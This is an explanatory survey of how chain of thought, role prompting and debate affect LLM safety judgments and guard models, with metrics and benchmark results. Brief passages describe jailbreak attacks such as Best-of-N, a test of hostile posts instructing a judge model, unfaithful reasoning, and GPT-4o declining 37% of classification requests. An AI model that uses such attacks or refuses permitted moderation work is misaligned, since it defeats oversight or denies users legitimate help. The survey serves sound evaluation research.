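# Chain-of-Thought, Role Prompting and Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Safety Judgments

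## What a safety judgment is and how the three methods change it

A safety judgment is a decision on whether a text is harmful or breaks a stated policy. It takes the form of a label, such as "unsafe", or a score, often with an explanation. Human moderators and small purpose-built classifiers long did this work. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have taken over part of it because they can apply a policy written in ordinary prose and give a reason for the verdict. Some are judge models, which are general language models instructed to judge through a prompt. Others are guard models, which developers train specifically to screen prompts or replies for harm.

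Both kinds make mistakes, and researchers have tried three methods of reducing them. In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In role prompting, the prompt tells the model which role to take when judging. In multi-agent debate, several instances of a model read and answer one another's arguments before a vote or a judge decides the verdict. None of the three was originally developed for moderation, and much of the evidence for them still comes from arithmetic and general-knowledge questions.

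### Where models make safety judgments

The oldest use is moderating users' posts. Platforms previously relied on classifiers that needed thousands of hand-labelled examples and caught plain insults but missed sarcasm and coded language, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026). Language models handle sarcasm and coded language better, but they are too slow and expensive to run on every post on a large platform, so they typically review the cases that a smaller, faster model cannot settle. They may also draft the explanation that a user receives on appeal.

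A second use is screening a chatbot's traffic. A guard model such as Llama Guard or WildGuard checks the user's prompt before the chatbot answers, or the chatbot's reply before the user sees it. A prompt can be dangerous even if it contains no offensive words.

Researchers also need safety judgments to score jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model produce content it is trained to refuse. A study of jailbreaks may generate thousands of replies, and a judge model or a trained classifier decides which count as successes. Its errors distort the published attack success rate, and some attacks make this worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of such judges, includes an attack called Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 variations of one request and keeps the reply that looks most harmful. If all 10,000 replies were harmless, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand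 would still produce about ten false successes.

### What counts as the right answer

No instrument measures harm, so researchers compare a model's verdicts with human labels. People label the items using a written policy or scale, and researchers count how often the model's verdict matches theirs. In JailbreakQR, a dataset of 400 prompt-reply pairs, three annotators marked each jailbreak as failed, partly successful or successful, and the majority decided. The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used five levels, from outright refusal to full compliance, and counted level 3 (partial compliance with heavy caveats) and above as harmful.

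A safety label depends as much on the labelling policy as on the people applying it. That audit told its labellers to judge whether the model complied, even if the instructions it gave would fail in practice. StrongReject, a widely used jailbreak scorer, rates replies by how specific and convincing they are, on the view that a useless answer is not much of a success. JailbreakRadar, another scorer, counts incomplete or fictionalised help as a success if it is relevant and adds something to the request. A vague, half-fictional recipe for a poison could therefore count as a success under one policy and a failure under another, even if everyone agrees on what the text contains.

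Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six scorers on the same human-labelled data. Five of them need a general judge model, and Mu used the same underlying language model for all five, in an uncensored version that would not refuse to read the material. The scorers still differed in how well they matched the human labels. The best on the JailbreakQR dataset was JADES, which splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and grades the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of items, while prompts that asked for one overall verdict did noticeably worse. JADES and JailbreakQR come from the same researchers, which may have helped JADES there, but it also came first on a second dataset. The way a model is asked for a judgment evidently changes its answer, and all three methods depend on that.

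People disagree about what is harmful even when they apply the same policy. Kath and colleagues report only moderate agreement among annotators on a dataset made up mostly of implicit toxicity, where hostility is implied rather than stated. Labels also vary with temperament. In another study they cover, annotators with a strong tendency to belittle themselves marked more messages as harmful than annotators with a more rational outlook did. Judgments also differ between groups of people, so some researchers assign personas to models that annotate hate speech. When a judge model's label differs from the majority's, it may be an error or it may match the view of a sizeable minority of readers, and an accuracy figure does not distinguish the two.

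The choice of items to label also affects the result. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that four published safety judges performed only slightly better than chance on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies. But another automatic judge had already flagged every reply in the data as harmful, which removed the easy refusals, so the finding does not give the error rate on ordinary traffic.

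### Chain of thought

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, the intermediate steps in plain language and the answer, and the model then wrote similar steps for new questions. Researchers had already trained and prompted models to write intermediate computations on "scratchpads", mainly for work with computer programs, according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Researchers later found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question, without any examples, was often enough.

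Wei and colleagues gave two reasons for having a model write out its reasoning, and both apply to safety judgments. The model uses more computation on problems that need more steps, and a person can inspect the steps when the answer is wrong. In their tests, accuracy was about the same as without reasoning when the model printed a row of dots instead, and putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either. The content of the steps therefore seemed to matter, not just the extra computation, and the steps had to come before the answer.

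The gains were largest on long problems and very small or negative on the easiest one-step arithmetic. Safety judgments probably vary in the same way, since a bare threat needs no analysis, while a post that quotes abuse may need several inferences about who is speaking and why. A model's stated reason may also be unfaithful, meaning that it is not what produced the verdict. Wei and colleagues wrote that the steps suggest how a model might have reached its answer, but they left open what the underlying computation was.

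### Role prompting

These prompts use two kinds of roles. A persona is a role with a personality, a demographic identity or a political view ("you are a 60-year-old conservative"). A functional role is a job in the procedure, such as critic or defender. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a review of 141 studies, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction, although they classify expertise and an assigned stance as persona. They also note that designers often mix the two.

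*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) gives an early account of role prompting. Instead of spelling out the criteria for answering a moral question, a prompt writer could ask the model to answer as Gandhi or as Ayn Rand. The name is shorthand for a whole outlook, including biases and assumptions that would take paragraphs to describe. This makes role prompting attractive for safety judgments but also risky, because the prompt writer cannot see all the assumptions that come with the name. The role is meant to supply a relevant viewpoint, or several viewpoints if different instances of the model receive different roles.

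Evidence is mixed on whether assigning a role makes a model more accurate. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) tested role prompts with ChatGPT on twelve reasoning tests. Each prompt assigned the model a role, such as an excellent teacher, included a reply in which the model accepted the role, and then posed the question. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on one set of algebra problems, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a task of joining the last letters of several words. On the letter task, the role prompt produced step-by-step reasoning and the plain prompt did not, so much of the gain may come from chain of thought. In a broader test of 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) found no role that did significantly better than using no role.

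More recent work has not settled it. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts combining a role with step-by-step reasoning had 12–44% higher accuracy across 20 models. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared answers to 1,140 open-ended questions and concluded that expert roles mostly change the character of an answer. They helped with advice in medicine and psychology, but plain prompts were better for explaining concepts in law or finance. All of this work concerns knowledge and reasoning, whereas disputes over whether a post is hateful are partly about the reader's viewpoint. A role that has no effect on a model's algebra could therefore still change its verdict on a post, in either direction.

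### Multi-agent debate and the independent vote

Debate between AI systems began as a proposal for supervising machines more capable than their supervisors. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe a game in which two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which agent said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains by exposing the other's errors. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the researchers proposed to test by experiment. In their small first test, two agents argued over which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing pixels to a classifier that could see only six of them, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

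*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a more cooperative version. Several agents, all copies of one model, answer a question separately. Each agent then receives the others' answers and writes an updated one. This exchange repeats for a set number of rounds, with each agent speaking once per round. The agents usually converge, so no outside judge is necessary. With three agents and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic was 81.8%, compared with 67.0% for a single agent.

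Safety researchers have borrowed from both designs. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) describes a courtroom arrangement for grading text, in which a grader proposes a score, a critic attacks it, a defender answers and the grader revises. The HAJailBench researchers used their human-labelled jailbreak benchmark to test a similar procedure, in which a critic and a defender argue before a judge over whether a jailbreak worked. Researchers expect an opponent to find considerations that a lone judge missed.

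An independent vote could produce a similar gain with less computation. It takes the majority verdict from several judgments made without any exchange between the judges. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known form, self-consistency. The model answers the same question many times (40 in the main experiments), with some randomness in the wording so that its reasoning varies, and the most frequent final answer is chosen. The researchers reasoned that correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, the vote was 17.9 percentage points more accurate than a single chain of thought.

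A safety label usually has two values, so all wrong answers about a post are the same. Suppose a model labels a post correctly on 60% of its attempts. A majority vote of five attempts is then right about 68% of the time. If the model is right on only 40% of attempts, the majority is right about 32% of the time. Voting therefore reduces random error but reinforces systematic error, so a debate should be worth the extra computation on posts that a model usually mislabels.

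Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, doubt that debate improves answers by default. In their mathematical model, each agent holds a degree of belief in every possible answer and raises it whenever a peer gives that answer. If the agents are right 60% of the time, so are the answers they read, and the average belief in the correct answer doesn't change. (A process whose expected next value equals its present one is called a martingale.) Debate can change individual opinions, but it doesn't improve them on average unless something favours the better argument. In their experiments with five agents, voting averaged 76.9% over seven tests on one model, while the best form of debate averaged 73.8% and used more calls to the model.

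In the test closest to a safety judgment, however, debate did better than the vote. Models had to match human preference labels from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless replies. On a Llama model, one form of debate reached 54.0% against 49.7% for the vote, though neither figure is good. Theory is divided as well. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents both the martingale result and a competing proof that debate can beat voting under other assumptions. The underlying model seems to matter, since *When Debate Helps* (2026) found little gain over the vote with one small Qwen model and a persistent gain with a newer one. In the original setting, where the judge is weaker than the debaters, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the finding in its title, though results for the models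 were mixed.

### One post, four procedures

An invented post reads, "A man on the bus called my sister a [slur] today and nobody said a word. If you use that word, you are the problem." The post spells out the slur. The platform's policy, also invented, bans slurs but allows people to quote one to condemn it. The replies below illustrate what a model could return.

| Procedure | What the prompt asks | A possible reply |
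|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | Does this post break the policy? Answer "safe" or "unsafe" only. | Unsafe. |
| Chain of thought | Work out who uses the slur, against whom and for what purpose. Then give the label. | The writer repeats a stranger's insult and objects to it. The exception for condemnation applies. Safe. |
| Role prompt (persona) | You belong to the group that this slur targets. Does the post break the policy? | Safe, though seeing the word in full is unpleasant and a warning would help. |
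| Critic-defender debate | Critic: argue for removal. Defender: answer the critic. Judge: read both and decide. | The critic objects that the slur appears in full. The defender points to the last sentence and the exception. The judge returns "safe". |

An independent vote would run one of the single-judge prompts several times, perhaps five, and take the majority label. None of these procedures guarantees the better label. The chain of thought might leave out the exception, the persona might lead the model to choose removal, and a judge might rule for the critic because the critic wrote more.

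### Measuring a judge

The usual measures are calculated from four counts: harmful items flagged (true positives, TP), harmful items missed (false negatives, FN), harmless items flagged (false positives, FP) and harmless items passed (true negatives, TN).

- Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful: TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall, the share of harmful items that the judge flags: TP / (TP + FN)
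- False positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags: FP / (FP + TN)
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One of Mu's results shows why accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is not enough. On 330 replies, 73 of which people had labelled as successful jailbreaks, the JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate, but its precision was only 64.7%. Those percentages imply that it found 55 successes, missed 18 and raised 30 false alarms, for a recall of 75.3% and a false positive rate of 11.7%. A judge that called every reply a failure would have been 77.9% accurate without finding any successes.

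As harmful content becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of what a judge flags. If a judge with the same recall and false positive rate screens 10,000 posts, 100 of them harmful, it catches about 75 harmful posts but also flags about 1,150 harmless ones, so precision drops to around 6%. For this reason, many evaluations report recall at a fixed false positive rate. Evaluators raise the score threshold until the judge flags, say, no more than 1% of harmless items, then measure how many harmful items it still catches. Judges compared this way are equally strict with harmless text. The method requires an adjustable threshold, so it doesn't work for judges that return only a label.

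Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, whether two people or a person and a model, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

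In this example, two raters label the same 100 items. They agree that 20 are unsafe and 60 are safe, so pₒ is 0.80. Of the remaining 20, each rater calls a different 10 unsafe. Each rater has then used "unsafe" 30 times and "safe" 70 times, so pₑ is 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

Kappa also depends on how common the labels are. If the raters had agreed that 5 items were unsafe and 75 were safe, with the same 10 disagreements in each direction, they would still agree on 80 of 100 items, but chance agreement would be 0.745 and kappa about 0.22. A kappa from a dataset that is half harmful is therefore not directly comparable with one from ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is safe.

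## Step-by-step prompts that apply a moderation policy

HateGuard, an early moderation system based on chain of thought, was built to keep up with hate speech that changes with the news. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people coined insults such as "maskhole", which did not appear in the older posts used to train existing classifiers. *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best of four existing moderation tools reached an F1 of only 0.38 on tweets about the pandemic, the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In the first weeks of a new wave, nobody has enough labelled posts to retrain such a tool, so HateGuard changes the prompt instead of the model.

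### HateGuard's five questions

The researchers took a definition of hate speech (hatred, hostility or violence towards members of a race, nation, religion or other section of society) and split it into questions for GPT-4 to answer in order:

1. Target: does the post mention an identity group or a named individual?
2. Derogation: does it contain derogatory language, beyond casual swearing?
3. Direction: does the writer aim that language at the target?
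4. Incitation: does the language incite hate against the target?
5. Decision: given the earlier answers, is the post hateful?

Later questions include the answers to earlier ones. In one example, a tweet admires the Chinese New Year and then complains about "my stupid camera". The tweet contains a target and a derogatory word, but the word describes the camera, so the answer to question 3 is no. A classifier that has mostly learned which words occur together in hateful posts could easily miss this.

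To update the prompts, moderators supply a few posts from the start of a new wave. A keyword extractor picks out possible targets and insults, and a second program uses a database of English words to identify the new ones, which go into the questions. From ten early tweets about masks, the software found one target ("antimaskers") and two insults, and the list grew to 39 entries as the wave built up. HateGuard also adds terms from the posts it flags, so a false alarm could add a harmless word to the list.

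The main test used 4,000 tweets, 1,647 of them labelled hateful. HateGuard's accuracy was 94–95% in every quarter of the year. Two smaller classifiers, retrained each quarter on the previous quarter's tweets, served as baselines. One of them, based on the language model BERT, began at 74% accuracy and found 34% of the hateful tweets. By the last quarter, its accuracy was 83% and it found 80% of them. HateGuard's lead in accuracy was therefore largest at the start of a wave, before labelled data existed, and roughly halved once the classifier had some to train on.

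A comparison with an ordinary prompt is more informative about chain of thought. Vishwamitra and colleagues tested a general hate speech prompt from earlier work on ChatGPT. Its accuracy was 83–87% across the six topics, compared with 92–96% for HateGuard. Most of the improvement was in precision. On tweets about older people, for example, precision rose from 69% to 94%, while recall rose only from 88% to 94%. The ordinary prompt found most of the hateful tweets but also flagged many harmless ones.

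This result can't be attributed to the five questions alone, because HateGuard's prompts also contained a more specific definition and an up-to-date list of targets and insults. The researchers did not test a prompt that had those but lacked the steps. HateGuard also had an advantage because the people who labelled the tweets followed a code book with nearly the same questions: which identity the tweet mentions, whether the language is derogatory, and whom the writer directs it at. A system that follows the labellers' procedure should agree with them more often than one that has to infer what they meant by "hateful".

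### From a few questions to the whole policy

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times, so HateGuard's scores are now of historical interest. Many newer models reason before answering without being told to, and they can read far longer prompts. An operator can now put the whole policy into the prompt and let the model work out which steps it needs. This helps because real policies don't fit into five questions. Bluesky's is about 3,000 words long and Meta's about 26,000, according to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026).

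OpenAI released two models for this purpose in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anyone can download and run. They take a policy and a text, write out their reasoning, and return a decision. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video game forum whose owner wants to find posts about cheating. No standard safety classifier covers that, but the owner can write a rule for it and revise it the same day.

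Both are fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's general gpt-oss models, and they follow the design of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by reinforcement learning, rewarding labels that matched human experts' judgments. The tool therefore learned how to apply policies during training, and it receives the policy itself only when it is in use.

The results below come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the internal test, the model receives several policies at once and is scored as correct on a text only if it labels the text correctly under all of them.

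| Model | Right under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The percentages in the first column are low partly because a model must apply every policy correctly for a text to count as right. A model that applied each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right on only 47% of texts. The differences between models are more informative. The safeguard models beat the gpt-oss models they came from by 11.5 to 13.8 percentage points on the internal test, but by only 2.5 to 4.2 points on the two public ones. Since the gpt-oss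 models also reason before they answer, these gains come from the extra training in applying policies, not from reasoning itself.

A larger model can make up for lacking that training. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of safety classifiers, reports detection rates for eleven categories of harmful replies. The general-purpose gpt-oss-120b flagged a larger share than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b in all eleven, including 92.2% against 80.7% for sexual content. But detection rates don't count false alarms, so the larger model may just have been stricter.

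The guard model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) accepts a custom policy. In its optional reasoning mode, it applies the policy and names the violated categories before giving its verdict. Some guard models, such as GuardReasoner, learn from written examples of reasoning.

### The limits of reading the policy

According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard has two main limits. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it on complex risks, and reasoning about every post takes a lot of time and computation. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore has Safety Reasoner review only what smaller classifiers select. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computation in some of its product launches.

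A comparison from November 2026 supports the first limit. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that the AI company Reflection trained on its own policy with about 167,000 examples. The classifier writes no reasoning and never sees the policy in a prompt. The researchers still used the October 2025 safeguard models as OpenAI's entry, gave them the same policy and set them to their highest level of reasoning. Iris had an F1 of about 89% on both users' requests and chatbots' replies, while the safeguard models scored more than 10 points lower on each and used at least twice as much computation. However, the benchmark and policy were Reflection's own, and on public tests the best general reasoning model did slightly better than Iris.

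The same comparison shows that F1 at a model's default setting can hide a problem for operators who can tolerate only a few false alarms. After reasoning, a model tends to be almost certain of its label, so its scores cluster near 0 or 1. Raising the threshold to let more harmless items through then lets many harmful ones through too. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general reasoning model, nearly equalled Iris in F1 on requests. But when Ovalle and colleagues allowed each model to flag at most 5% of safe requests, DeepSeek caught only 46.6% of the harmful ones, against 78.6% for Iris.

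The written reasoning is not always reliable either. OpenAI did not train the models' chains of thought to have any particular content, and warns that they can include invented material or language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt. A moderator who reads the reasoning may therefore find a rule in it that the operator never wrote.

Posts can also contain instructions addressed to the judge. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user tried to make the model print a phrase that its operator had forbidden. The smaller safeguard model didn't print it in 51% of cases, compared with 64% for gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI ran that test in a chat setting, which it doesn't recommend for the safeguard models, so the figures only suggest that they might follow instructions in a hostile post.

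OpenAI and ROOST, which develops open-source tools for online safety, published a *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) on how to write the policy. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added ready-made policies on subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. According to OpenAI, even experienced teams often struggle to turn a safety goal into precise rules, which can leave gaps in protection or make filtering too broad.

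### What the instruction to reason adds

HateGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard each combine reasoning with other changes. Two smaller studies come closer to testing the step-by-step instruction alone, though both used models that newer versions have replaced.

In *Munich_Z@GermEval Shared Task 2025*, Ludwig and Altmann (2025) tested four prompts on a German competition task about attacks on the "free democratic basic order", the constitutional core of the German state. The model had to sort tweets into four classes: subversive (calls to overthrow the government by force), agitation (such as propaganda and banned symbols), legitimate criticism, and none of these. The test used 200 tweets, 50 from each class.

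| Prompt | Phi-4 14B | Command-R+ | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class definitions | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Definitions and step-by-step instruction | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Definitions and eight worked examples | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Separate yes/no questions | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

*F1 on the 200 tweets; random guessing scored 0.29.*

The first two rows use the same definitions, so comparing them is a fairer test of reasoning than HateGuard's. But the comparison is between a short justification and a guided one, because the plain prompt also told the model to explain its reasoning briefly. The step-by-step prompt added instructions to consider what each class requires, how the classes differ and which features the tweet has.

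The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the published results are inconsistent. Each class has the same number of tweets, so average recall should equal the share of tweets classified correctly. The two figures match to within a point for three of the prompts. For the plain prompt, however, average recall across the three models was about 37%, while the breakdown by class implies that 49% of tweets were classified correctly. Chain of thought improved on the plain prompt by about 17 points in average recall and about 6 points in the share classified correctly.

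Worked examples helped about as much as the step-by-step instruction, but on different tweets. The share of agitation tweets that the models classified correctly rose from 48% to 56% with the instruction and to 67% with examples. The example answers pointed out slogans that are banned in Germany, which a model can't derive from a definition that mentions only "propaganda". For legitimate criticism, the instruction raised the share from 67% to 77%, while examples barely changed it. The separate yes/no questions, the design closest to HateGuard's, did worse than the step-by-step prompt on all three models, but the yes/no prompt also left out the class definitions and asked for very short answers.

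None of the prompts improved accuracy much on subversive tweets, of which the models got only about a quarter right. Many of the hardest ones called for Chancellor Merkel or her party to go but didn't mention force. The definition required force, but the labellers had marked these tweets as subversive. A model that carefully applies the written definition will therefore disagree with the label, and more reasoning won't help. The competition's winner scored 0.71, well above the best prompt's 0.57, but on the competition's test data rather than these 200 tweets.

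In the other study, *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) changed only the profanity in sentences from HateCheck, a set of short hand-written test cases. They masked swear words in sentences that had them and added one to the end of sentences that didn't. Adding a swear word to a harmless sentence made all the models much more likely to label it hateful. Masking the swear words in harmless sentences removed most of the false alarms.

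They then compared a prompt that allowed only a label with one that required two or three sentences of reasoning first. In the introduction, they write that chain of thought often made models more sensitive to profanity, but in the conclusion they limit this mainly to the smaller models. Results on REACT, a second dataset with posts in Russian, Ukrainian and Afrikaans, fit the conclusion better. The figures below show the percentage of posts each model labelled correctly, first with the label-only prompt and then with reasoning.

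| Model | Harmless, with profanity | Hateful, with profanity | Hateful, no profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 → 83 | 81 → 89 | 57 → 69 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 88 → 78 | 80 → 85 | 64 → 65 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 77 → 79 | 90 → 87 | 74 → 68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83 → 89 | 96 → 73 | 77 → 53 |

Reasoning made the two smallest models stricter, so they caught more hate but also flagged more harmless swearing. It made the two larger models more lenient, so they flagged less of everything. Gemma 3 gained 6 points on harmless swearing and lost 24 on hate without profanity. In most of these cases, chain of thought seems to have changed how readily the models flagged text without making them much better at telling hateful text from safe text.

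The wording of the prompt may explain some of this. Ye and colleagues told the models to check for profanity or offensive language first and then decide whether the text was hateful, which draws attention to the cue under study. HateGuard also has an early question about derogatory language, but it includes a later question about whom the writer is insulting, a step that Ye and colleagues' prompt lacked. A different set of steps might have had a different effect.

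Labelled examples helped the models detect hate without profanity more than reasoning did. With a few examples and no reasoning, all four models caught 79–85% of it. Asking for reasoning as well lowered the rate by 8 to 16 points, depending on the model. However, the examples also led three of the four models to flag more harmless swearing.

### What the policy text adds

Majumdar and colleagues varied the policy itself, using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and much newer models. The shortest prompt contained only the definitions of Bluesky's labels, in 242 words. Longer versions added the principles behind the policy, detailed rules with exceptions, or both. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. HateGuard's gain over the ordinary prompt also came mainly from fewer false alarms, which suggests that its more specific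 definition may explain much of that gain.

On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 with the full policy reached an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Only 27 of those posts were unsafe, and the model found 18 of them (67% recall), so classifying a few posts differently would change the score noticeably. Replacing the rules with examples of past decisions gave an F1 of 0.59 and cost nearly three times as much.

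A safety model trained to follow custom policies did worse here than the general model it came from. Mistral's Shieldstral flagged 34% of the random posts, though fewer than 3% were unsafe. Its F1 was 0.13, while the general Mistral model scored 0.35 with the same policy. The researchers did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads only text and could not have handled the images in many posts.

Models can also apply the same policy differently. The researchers asked Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 to justify their labels by citing rules. On posts that Gemma labeled rude and Qwen labeled safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers then judged which decision was better where the models disagreed, but their agreement with each other was only fair (Cohen's kappa of 0.27).

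## GuardReasoner and the tests of guard models that reason first

Developers can prompt a guard model to reason or train it to do so. In January 2025, a team based mostly at the National University of Singapore introduced GuardReasoner, a guard model trained to write a few steps of analysis before each verdict. It scored higher than guard models that return only a label, and several later guard models use the same approach. Other researchers then removed the reasoning but kept everything else the same, and most of the advantage disappeared.

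### Training GuardReasoner

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, started from four public datasets of labelled prompts and replies. The labels cover up to three questions: whether the user's prompt is harmful, whether the chatbot's reply is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused. The datasets contained no reasoning, so the researchers gave GPT-4o the prompt, the reply and the correct labels, and asked it to write reasoning in small steps consistent with those labels. This produced 127,544 examples with about 460,000 steps in total, or three to four per example on average.

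GPT-4o was therefore given the label before it wrote each piece of reasoning, so the examples show how to argue for a label but not necessarily how to work out which label is right.

Training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the reasoning and the labels when it receives the prompt and the reply. It does this by minimising

−log P(reasoning, labels | instruction, prompt, reply)

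averaged over the examples. The largest GuardReasoner writes about 260 tokens (words or pieces of words) per query, while a label-only version writes 17. Most of the text that it learns to reproduce is therefore reasoning, and only a small part is the verdict.

The second stage is a form of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. The researchers had the fine-tuned model answer each training example several times, with some randomness. If some of its answers were right and others wrong, they treated the example as hard and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Three more models, each trained on a different part of the data, supplied further hard examples. The final sets held between 14,000 and 23,000 pairs, depending on the size of the model. The loss for one pair is

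−α log σ(A − B)

Here A measures how much more probable the right answer has become since the start of this stage, and B measures the same for the wrong answer. The logistic function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the right answer gains probability relative to the wrong one. The weight α runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and is larger for examples the model got wrong more often.

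Liu and colleagues trained versions of GuardReasoner from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on 13 benchmarks. The largest version averaged an F1 of about 84 out of 100. Llama Guard 3, a label-only guard built from the same base model, scored 63.3, and GPT-4o with a chain-of-thought prompt scored 78.6.

Some of these gaps are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. Commercial models often declined to process the harmful text. GPT-4o rejected 37% of requests, and the researchers counted each rejection as a verdict of "harmful" or "refused". Llama Guard 3 was trained on different data from GuardReasoner. The strongest label-only guard, WildGuard, scored 82.0, only about two points below GuardReasoner.

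The researchers also asked three annotators to recheck GuardReasoner's apparent errors after seeing its explanations. The corrected labels raised its score to 91.0. But because the annotators rechecked only apparent errors, their corrections could hardly have lowered the score.

To find out where the gain came from, Liu and colleagues trained the same base models in simpler ways.

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
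|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, WildGuard's data | 74.3 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Labels only, all four datasets | 74.7 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning and labels, all four datasets | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| The same, then preference training | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

*Average F1 over the three tasks.*

Preference training added a point at most. Nearly all of the gain seems to come from reasoning, which adds 6 points in the smallest model and 16 in the largest. But of the label-only models trained on all four datasets, the largest did worst, scoring 11 points lower than when it was trained on WildGuard's dataset alone. Most of that drop came from one task, recognising refusals, where its F1 fell from 87.7 to 56.6. There is no obvious reason why more data would make a label-only model so much worse at this, so something probably went wrong in training the label-only control, which would make reasoning look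 better than it is.

### LeanGuard removes only the reasoning

In June 2026, Na (2026) ran a new control for *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, training Llama 3.2 1B on GuardReasoner's examples in two ways. One version learned to write the reasoning and then the labels, and the other learned to write only the labels. Both trained for one pass over the data with the same settings, and Na repeated each run three times with different random seeds. The comparison also included T5, an older type of language model.

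| Base model | Parameters | Reasoning, then labels | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

*Average F1 over the three tasks, three runs each.*

On Llama, the difference is well within the variation between runs. T5 did much worse with reasoning, which Na attributes partly to a known weakness of such models when they generate longer text. ModernBERT has no reasoning score because it is an encoder, which reads the whole text at once and returns label scores without writing anything. Na released the trained encoder as LeanGuard. It is a third the size of the smallest GuardReasoner, which scored 82.05 in Na's test. ModernBERT is a newer design than Llama 3.2, so its lead may have little to do with skipping the reasoning. Still, the result shows that a small label-only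 classifier can keep up with guard models that reason first on these benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues' label-only 1B model scored 74.7 on much the same data, nearly 7 points below Na's. Differences in scoring can't explain the gap, because the two teams' scores for the finished GuardReasoner-1B are within half a point of each other. The gap is slightly larger than the whole gain that Liu and colleagues attributed to reasoning at that size.

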